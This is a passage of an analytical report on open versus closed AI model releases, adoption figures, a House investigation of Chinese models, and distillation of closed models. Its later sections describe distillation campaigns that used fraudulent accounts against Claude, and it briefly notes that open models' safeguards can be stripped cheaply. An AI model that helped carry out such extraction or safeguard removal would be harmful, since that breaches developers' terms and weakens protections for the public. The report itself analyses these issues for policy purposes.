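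A partial rule can also move profits abroad. Xu and colleagues' full-openness requirement is such a rule, because it binds only the incumbent. Suppose the entrant is foreign and everyone else is in the country that passes the law. At k = 0.26, total welfare falls by 4.6, but the country loses 11.6 because the entrant's profit of 7.0 goes abroad. At k = 0.2, the country gains about 91 even without the entrant's profit. A government worried about helping foreign rivals would therefore need to know how strongly customers are tied to its own developers' models.

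### Missing measurements

Nobody has measured k, and Xu and colleagues chose their values to illustrate the three strategies. A transparency score can't be used as the measure of openness in their model, because it doesn't measure how much a disclosure reduces the work of adapting an AI model. Computing bills don't measure that work either. In one project that Xu and colleagues cite, fine-tuning a model for two hours cost about $3 in computing, but the researchers rated the effort of putting it into practice as high.

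To fill this gap, they propose randomly assigning similar teams different amounts of practice with one model, then giving them new tasks on either that model or a competitor's. If practice cut the cost of the tasks much more on the first model than on the competitor's, engineers' experience would be mostly specific to one model, as the trap requires. Researchers would still need data on fees, revenues and how useful particular disclosures are to predict what a law would do.

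Qiu and colleagues also use illustrative numbers. They don't estimate how much reputation a developer gains from openness or how much a real rule costs it, and they leave out safety risks. Their model has only one developer, so it can't show how a release helps a rival. Both papers reduce openness to a single number, although a law can require a developer to publish its safety tests but not its weights.

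Jamison and Yu fit their model to data, but the result depends on a value they had to assume. To estimate the cost of openness, they first assume that each developer who adopts an AI model is worth 2.5 to the AI model's owner, in the units of their own model. They then use the resulting costs to estimate that same value and get 0.03. They considered repeating the calculation until the two figures agreed, but it was numerically unstable.

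## What release records and adoption data show

Release dates are public, so we can check whether real followers open their models while leaders keep theirs closed. Adoption is harder to observe because people can run a downloaded model without telling its developer. Download counts, marketplace records and a congressional investigation each provide partial evidence of it.

### Who opened and who closed

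The table lists releases that show a developer's policy or a change in it. "Open" means anyone could download the weights, whatever the licence.

| Date | Developer | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | OpenAI | GPT-1 and GPT-2 | Open |
| June 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | Closed |
| February 2023 | Meta | First Llama | Approved researchers only |
| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 | Open |
| September 2023 | Mistral | Mistral 7B | Open |
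| February 2024 | Mistral | Mistral Large | Closed |
| December 2024 – January 2025 | DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | Open |
| April 2025 | Meta, Alibaba | Llama 4, Qwen3 | Open |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss | Open |
| September 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | Closed |
| June 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | Open |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Open |
| August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer | Open |
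| August 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Open |
| August 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | Open |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | Open |

Anthropic has never published Claude's weights. Google has kept Gemini closed while releasing the smaller Gemma models. Mistral's practice has varied. It published the weights of later versions of Mistral Large, but Lambert (2026) noted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that the weights of Mistral Large 4 weren't yet available when Mistral announced it in October 2026.

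### OpenAI's two changes of policy

When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy until then because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during its legal dispute with Musk.

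OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private in 2020 but described the model's size and training in a paper. For GPT-4, in March 2023, it withheld those details too, citing both competition and safety. The email shows that Sutskever had planned the change years before OpenAI had a lead to protect, so that lead may not fully explain why OpenAI became less open.

The second change came after DeepSeek released R1. Within two weeks, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that open source wasn't the top priority. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August. Two days later, it launched GPT-5, a stronger, closed model.

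### Meta closes and partly reopens

Zuckerberg hinted at a change at Meta in July 2025, when he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Meta presented the closure as temporary, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it hoped to release later versions under an open-source licence.

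Meta later published Muse weights, starting with Muse Glimmer on 10 August, more than a year after its previous open model. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta trained it on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models, so outsiders got some of what Muse Spark had learned, but not its weights.

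On 15 October Meta released a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. *Introducing Muse Spark Open* (Meta, 2026) presents it as the most capable American open-weight model so far, and *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2. Meta gave the model extra safety training before the release, and Lambert estimates that this lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability by about one point.

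By then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Meta had started offering version 1.3 on 2 September (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026) and had unveiled the stronger Muse Wonder a few days before the open release. Both newer models are closed. Meta published its best model in the Llama years, but it now publishes an older one after it has a better one to sell.

### Chinese developers that kept their best models closed

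Alibaba did much the same before Meta did. It published most Qwen models but kept the largest ones, called Max, for paying customers. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, lists three such closed models from the Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 generations, alongside smaller Qwen3.6 models with freely available weights. Alibaba had also started charging for its coding tool. The article connects these changes with turnover in the Qwen team's leadership and suggests that Alibaba now prioritized revenue from its top models over having as many users as possible.

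Alibaba then changed course when it launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026 and announced that it would open a Max model for the first time (Lv, *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, 2026). It released the weights on 13 August, according to Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026). Moonshot had waited 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. During these delays, each company was the only seller of its model, but for a far shorter period than Meta gave itself with Muse Spark 1.2.

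The Chinese government could also close models that their developers would prefer to open. In July 2026 officials discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models at meetings that involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The limits could cover both open and closed models. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) reports that they might apply only to future models and that Beijing might never adopt them. Alibaba and Zhipu both published weights in August.

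### Research papers that companies delay

A developer can also become less open by publishing less of its research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly every model in the table. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Google's AI chief Jeff Dean told staff that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products.

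The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made publishing research harder still. Seven current and former researchers described tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Outsiders can't count unpublished papers, so most of the evidence comes from insiders, whose accounts don't show how much useful work the company has held back.

DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* in 2025 describing how it trained R1. Google's researchers could use that method immediately. If DeepSeek's researchers have to wait six months for a comparable paper from Google, they may have worked out the method themselves by the time it appears.

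### How far open models trail closed ones

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap varies by skill. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

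Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of economically useful tasks into one score. In August 2026 it gave Qwen3.8-Max 58 points, one more than Claude Opus 4.8, and put Qwen's cost at $1.13 per task, compared with $2.03 for Opus. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that this placed Qwen fifth overall and second among open-weight models, behind Kimi K3. The other three models above it were closed.

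These scores can't be compared across long periods. The best Chinese open model scored 68.4 in January 2026, but the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max later scored 58, so Artificial Analysis must have made its index harder in between.

The gap has probably grown since August. By mid-October, Lambert was comparing Muse Wonder with new closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and asking what had happened to Moonshot and Zhipu since their summer releases. All these estimates also cover only models that the public can use. A closed developer may finish a model months before it sells access, so the estimates understate how far open models are behind the strongest models in existence.

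### Do followers open and leaders close?

The record supports the second half of this prediction better than the first. Since GPT-3, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been at or near the front, and none of them has published the weights of its best language model. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss while selling stronger models. This resembles the partial release that a leader might choose in Mladenovic and colleagues' game, since it probably helps the strongest rivals very little.

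DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all published their main models while they were behind the American leaders. But other developers that were behind have kept some models closed. Meta kept Muse Spark closed while it was still trying to catch up, and Bloomberg described the overhaul that produced the model as an effort to keep pace with rivals. Mistral was well behind OpenAI when it kept the first Mistral Large closed. xAI, which Lambert places in the second tier of American developers, published Grok 1 but kept Grok 4.1 private.

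Whether Alibaba fits the pattern of closing models when ahead and opening them when behind depends on who its rivals are. Qwen3.7-Max was the highest-scoring Chinese model when it came out, and Alibaba kept it closed. Kimi K3 then scored higher than any Qwen model, and Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max a few weeks later. If Alibaba mainly competes with other Chinese companies, it fits. But it was behind the American leaders both times, so a rule based on worldwide ranking would wrongly predict that its closed models were open. Lv instead attributes the change to DeepSeek having shown that an open developer could win a distinct part of the market.

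Developers' interest in selling access to their models explains the release record about as well as their rank does. Meta published its best models while it earned nothing from selling access to them, and stopped at about the time it began building a business around Muse. Alibaba closed its largest models when it wanted more revenue from them. The leading developers have the most sales to lose, so both explanations predict that they will stay closed.

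Nationality also complicates the comparison, because nearly all the open developers closest behind the leaders are Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Chinese developers may also need to publish weights to reach some foreign customers, since an American company that won't send its data to China can still run a Chinese model on American servers. Three leaders and perhaps ten followers are too few to separate the effects of rank, sales and government policy.

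### Counting downloads and derivatives

The most detailed adoption figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand older monthly figures for six large developers, and from July 2025 their own program recorded every model's total each day. They removed unusual spikes from the older data and assigned each model to the country where its developer has its headquarters.

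European models led in downloads at first because of Mistral, and American models took over after Llama 3. Chinese models passed American models in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, about twice Llama's 476 million.

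Other counts also put China ahead but disagree about how far.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Models of all kinds | One recent year, published December 2025 | 17.1% | Lower |
| Hugging Face | Downloads on its site | February 2025 – February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | November 2023 – March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

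*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) includes image generators and many small specialised models, categories in which Qwen and DeepSeek matter less. The second row comes from Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, as summarised in daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. Lambert and Brand left out most specialised models to track the models that drive the field forward. The shares in the last row are calculated from their totals for the three regions.

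A derivative is a model made by adapting another. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by the label where uploaders name the original model. They exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only change the file format. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, almost all of it from Qwen.

Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in its summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Google came second with 82,506, and Qwen had 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, which comes to roughly 40,000, or more than a quarter of Qwen's total.

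New and competitive American models have done better than these totals suggest. Lambert and Brand score each model by dividing its downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. The larger gpt-oss model scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. The Chinese model MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after three months. Zhipu's GLM-5 matched gpt-oss's score of 20 at one month but dropped to 7 by the third month. OpenAI had released only two sizes of gpt-oss, but by spring 2026 they were getting more downloads each month than everything Mistral had ever published.

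### Why downloads don't measure use or revenue

Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files, so its download counts don't measure how much a model is used. A company's automated software tests may request the same small model thousands of times without using its answers. Another company may download a model once, copy it to its own servers and serve millions of customers. The count also excludes downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

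Repeated requests raise the download counts of small models most. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Older models have also had longer to accumulate downloads, and no model released in 2026 was among the site's 25 most downloaded.

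Derivatives are a slightly better sign that someone has worked with a model, but most have few users. Across all models on the site, 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to theCUBE Research. Uploaders can also inflate the number of derivatives. Lambert and Brand attribute a sudden jump in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past their filter.

OpenRouter, the marketplace for model access, measures actual use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Among open models there, the Chinese share rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. Lambert and Brand take this as support for their download figures, because both show China overtaking the United States in the summer of 2025. The two measures agree much less about individual companies:

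- Meta's share of tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August, yet Llama 3.1 8B was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026.
- Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2% of tokens by January, with few downloads to show for it.

Meta's zero means only that no Llama model made the top ten, because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for just the ten most used open models each month. The data also leave out closed models, large companies' private servers and anyone who buys access elsewhere, so they can't show whether open models are taking customers from closed ones. In July 2026, Daniel Newman, who runs the research company Futurum, called it baseless to suggest that American companies would abandon the leading American developers for Chinese open models, and these figures don't contradict him.

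When someone uses an open model through a cloud provider, the provider gets the money, and the developer gets a share only if the licence or a contract requires one. A popular release can therefore earn its developer nothing, which is one reason Moonshot and Meta have added conditions for large companies.

### American products built on Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China spent seven months investigating three American companies and published their findings in November 2026. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes disclosures by two of them. Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

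DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, so a survey of spending on AI suppliers would have missed this activity.

The third company was Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In March 2026 it launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. After a user found Kimi's name in the model's identifier, Anysphere confirmed the model's origin and called the omission a mistake, according to TechCrunch. Anysphere said about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the original model and the rest into its own training. Moonshot said the use was authorised, through a hosting company that had a commercial agreement with it.

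Composer 2 shows how much of a spillover may go unseen. Anysphere avoided the cost of training a large model from scratch, and Moonshot would have got no public credit if the user hadn't noticed the name. The committees chose the three companies as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate what share of American companies use Chinese models.

### The House report and the open-weights letter

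The two committee chairmen, both Republicans, compare Chinese models with Huawei equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect Chinese models to be harder to trace, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also see new licences that charge large users, and Beijing's talks about restricting access, as signs that depending on cheap models may become expensive.

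DoorDash's evidence gives this argument some support. The company estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, although it could switch away from most of the others more easily. This is a rare real example of the switching costs that Xu and colleagues had to assume.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker in other respects. Running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, as the committees accept. If Beijing stopped new releases, Airbnb could keep using the Qwen models it already has, though they would gradually fall behind newer models. The chairmen's remaining concern is that a model may behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests don't detect, and running it on American servers wouldn't prevent that.

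The chairmen also warn about misuse. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and public reports linked break-ins at several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 to an attack tool that used a DeepSeek model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the chairmen's proposed bans on Chinese models in federal contract work and critical infrastructure among 12 recommendations. These bans address only dependence, because an attacker could still download the weights.

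Supporters of open models had made their case in the July letter against restrictions, which Microsoft organised. It had 235 signatories by early August, with OpenAI a later addition, according to Willison (2026). DoorDash signed it too. The full text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), contains arguments about both competition and safety:

- **Competition.** Customers who can run a model themselves aren't tied to one supplier, and many companies can build on a model that only a few could afford to train.
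- **Safety.** Defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Outside researchers can find flaws in open models, whereas a few closed models could each fail in ways that nobody outside the company would detect.

OpenRouter's records fit the argument about competition. Meta went from the largest share to none in seven months, and Xiaomi won more than a quarter of the market in about a month, so users evidently switch open models easily. However, a marketplace is designed for switching, and DoorDash's six-month estimate suggests that switching is slower inside a company's own systems.

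The signatories offer less evidence on safety. They rely mainly on the history of open-source software, where a maintainer can fix a flaw and users can install the new version. They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions without safeguards, and objects that each developer decides alone whether a model is safe to release. According to Lambert's summary, Brand has replied to such worries by pointing out that people regularly get round closed models' safeguards too.

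The signatories ask the government for computing power, shared datasets and restraint in regulation, but the letter doesn't commit them to releasing anything. OpenAI and Google could sign it, keep their best models closed and still benefit from open models that others publish. Anthropic is not among the signatories.

### The case for more American open models

The chairmen and the letter's signatories agree that the United States should have more open models of its own. Lambert has campaigned for this since August 2025 through the ATOM Project, which gave *The ATOM Report* its name. Lambert's newsletter also signed the letter. Lambert argues that American researchers need open models to keep making basic advances, and that without American ones, research will increasingly build on Chinese models.

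There is some reason to expect that new American models would find users. Lambert observes that Western open models get far more adoption than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, and gpt-oss's download scores support this. But there have been few strong Western models to adopt. Lambert wrote in October 2026 that without Meta's and Reflection's new models, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

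More American releases would also give Chinese developers more to study, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to preserve the American lead. The drawback may be small if American companies continue to release only models weaker than the Chinese models already available. Lambert puts Muse Spark Open behind both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

Muse Spark Open also isn't a free replacement for the companies in the House investigation. Its licence requires a separate agreement from any business that earns more than $20 million a month and uses the model in its products. Airbnb and DoorDash both earn far more than that, so they would have to negotiate with Meta before switching to it from the Qwen models they now use without paying Alibaba.

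## Distillation from closed models

Companies can adapt Muse Spark Open because Meta published its weights. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, but rivals can still reproduce some of Claude's abilities through distillation, by training their own models on Claude's answers.

### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing faulty software. It could distil a stronger model in four steps:

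1. The developer collects thousands of prompts, each containing a faulty program and a request to fix it.
2. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the replies, including any explanations.
3. It runs the repaired programs and discards the replies that don't work, along with near-duplicates.
4. It trains its own model (the student) to predict the remaining replies, one token at a time.

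At each point in a reply, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it assigns probability p to the token the teacher wrote, its error is −ln p, which is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the average error, so the student answers more like the teacher, including on prompts it hasn't seen.

Distillation originally had a narrower meaning. In a 2015 paper, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, not just the token it chose. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that API customers can't do this because they don't see all of those probabilities.

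A teacher model can also write practice tasks or grade the student's work, which makes it hard to say where distillation ends. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives the example of a developer that uses GPT to create training data for a small tool that turns PDFs into text. The developer then uses the tool to process a large collection of documents and trains a new model on the resulting text. People could reasonably disagree about whether the new model is distilled from GPT.

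### What the student learns

A student model learns skills that appear in the teacher's replies, such as how to plan a long task or when to use a search tool. It may also learn some of the teacher's training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) warns that if a teacher can recite examples its developer paid for, students trained on its outputs may learn those examples.

A student model doesn't necessarily learn its teacher's safeguards. It learns to refuse dangerous requests only if it trains on suitable refusals, and a developer that mainly wants the student to code well has little reason to collect them. Anthropic therefore expects most models distilled without permission to lack Claude's protections.

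Distillation doesn't give a rival the teacher's weights or training code, and it can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from the results. The student has to generate those attempts itself, and Interconnects notes that this takes most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic's report of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's outputs to improve their own models. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's terms forbid such training, and the company doesn't sell Claude in China.

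| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted | Grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and rewording politically sensitive answers | Request data that led to specific researchers |

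MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that other companies had corroborated some of them. It published a summary but not the underlying records. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Its publisher, SCSP, is a Washington think tank that favours stronger protection for American models.

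Some of the exchanges may not have become training data. American security agencies later said that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work. That use would still break Anthropic's rules, but it wouldn't directly train a MiniMax model.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported the accusation for Fortune the next day, without a reply from any of the three companies. Other people in China have responded to this and later accusations:

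- Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called them an attempt to "kick away the ladder", according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian added that distillation is common throughout the industry.
- A memo from Fudan University interprets American policy as an effort to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests.

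Tian's point defends the technique, but it doesn't answer the charge that the companies used false accounts.

### Later accusations

In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba had not answered Chen and Zhang's request for comment when their article appeared. Anthropic published more figures in September, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them for five companies. The periods differ, so the last column of this table gives the daily average for each total.

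| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is at most about 850 a day per account, so software must have sent most of them. The two Alibaba totals cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

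OpenAI has made similar accusations. After R1 came out, it accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. On 30 September 2026, it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The American government had already taken the companies' side. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft", and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and called distillation the core of their strategy.

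Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 about seven months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions of those models. The list for Moonshot includes the smaller gpt-oss model, whose Apache 2.0 licence doesn't restrict training on its outputs.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". China also warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

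### Measuring what a student gains

To measure how much a teacher model helps, researchers have to train the same student model with and without the teacher's outputs. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) did this with two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The teachers were commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which supplied summaries of their reasoning.

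| What the student trained on | Score on GSM8K | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| The teachers' reasoning | 52–55% | 12–16% |

On GSM8K, training on the teachers' reasoning raised the student's score about 50 points more than training on the questions and answers alone. On MATH, the reasoning added at most 5 points, because the questions and answers had already raised the score by 10. Comparing the distilled student only with the untrained one would wrongly attribute those 10 points to the teachers' reasoning.

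This student could hardly solve any of the problems at first, and a stronger student may have less to gain. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found this pattern in particle physics, using small models trained to identify the particles that produced sprays of debris in a collider. All 30 distilled students did better than the same models trained without a teacher, and stronger teachers helped more, but the student that started out best gained least. These students learned from the teachers' probabilities, which closed language models don't normally reveal, so the size of the gains may not carry over to chatbots.

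A student model also gains more from reasoning than from answers alone. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed OpenAI model that returns its final responses but not its reasoning, as the teacher. Training the student on Luna's responses plus reasoning text from another source raised its score by 8.93 points on GSM8K and 6.40 points on MATH-500, compared with training on the responses alone.

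A student model's size limits how much it can learn from a teacher model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, using AIME, a maths contest, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
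| Qwen 32B (student) | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B (student) | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B (student) | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student reached 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA. Judging by MATH alone would overstate how much of R1's ability the student gained through distillation.

### How much of a rival's progress it explains

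None of these experiments copied a whole frontier model, so estimates of how important distillation is to Chinese developers rest on indirect evidence. The security agencies consider distillation central. Anthropic says the rapid advances of the companies it accused depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation made a follower's computing go three times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold.

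Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot in the February report. One stage of Olmo 3's later training used 20 billion. Interconnects thought the MiniMax and Moonshot amounts were large enough that they could meaningfully improve a model, but it called DeepSeek's share negligible.

I would be more cautious about dismissing DeepSeek's share.

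Assuming the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, its 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI says about 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. The 12.1 million exchanges of July would come to at least 120 billion tokens.

Sceptics argue that these tokens mainly help a model get started. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay written at the AI company Zyphra, attributes the big improvements to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that this can work without starting from examples of reasoning, though less efficiently. The essay concludes that losing access to American models wouldn't slow Chinese developers much.

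That conclusion may go too far, because a closed model can also help with reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, some of the campaigns sought tens of thousands of new practice tasks, and DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. The essay itself lists creating varied tasks and scoring answers reliably as major difficulties. A developer could solve these problems without Claude, but probably more slowly.

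Test scores over time don't show how much distillation helped Chinese developers catch up. On an Epoch AI index that SCSP reproduces, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. Most of that period came before the earliest campaigns described in the agencies' advisory. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the alleged distillation continued, though it might have grown further without distillation. SCSP accepts that the scores can't separate copying from Chinese developers' own engineering.

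A complete cut-off would be a better test of how much followers depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that it would cause a temporary setback and hurt independent developers most, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data. On the present evidence, distillation probably saves followers considerable time and money but is unlikely to account for most of their progress.

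### What is left to pay for the leader's training run

Suppose a leader spends $700 million training a model. Its advantage over rivals earns it $100 million a month for 12 months, after which newer models replace it. A follower recovers a share s of that advantage after d months, and the leader's monthly earnings fall by the same share. In millions of dollars, the leader earns:

100d + 100(1 − s)(12 − d)

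| Share the follower recovers | When | Leader's earnings | Left after training costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1,200 million | $500 million |
| 50% | After 4 months | $800 million | $100 million |
| 80% | After 4 months | $560 million | −$140 million |
| 80% | After 8 months | $880 million | $180 million |

If the follower catches up after four months, the leader breaks even when the follower recovers 62.5% of the advantage. A leader that expects the follower to recover more than that has no financial reason to train the model. But a delay can make the investment profitable even if the follower eventually recovers most of the advantage.

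Distillation causes only part of this loss, because the follower also does its own research. Suppose the follower would recover 40% after four months by itself and 60% with distillation. The leader earns $880 million without distillation and $720 million with it, so distillation costs the leader $160 million. Attributing the whole $480 million that the leader loses to the follower to distillation would overstate this cost by a factor of three.

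The follower may pay for the answers it collects, but the payment makes little difference. At a hypothetical price of $20 per million tokens, even 400 billion tokens would bring the leader only $8 million.

### Hidden reasoning and narrower access

A closed developer can protect its earnings by giving rivals less to learn from. Google's Gemini used to show its reasoning, but Google later hid it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Researchers also lost access to that reasoning, which prominent early work on reasoning models had built on.

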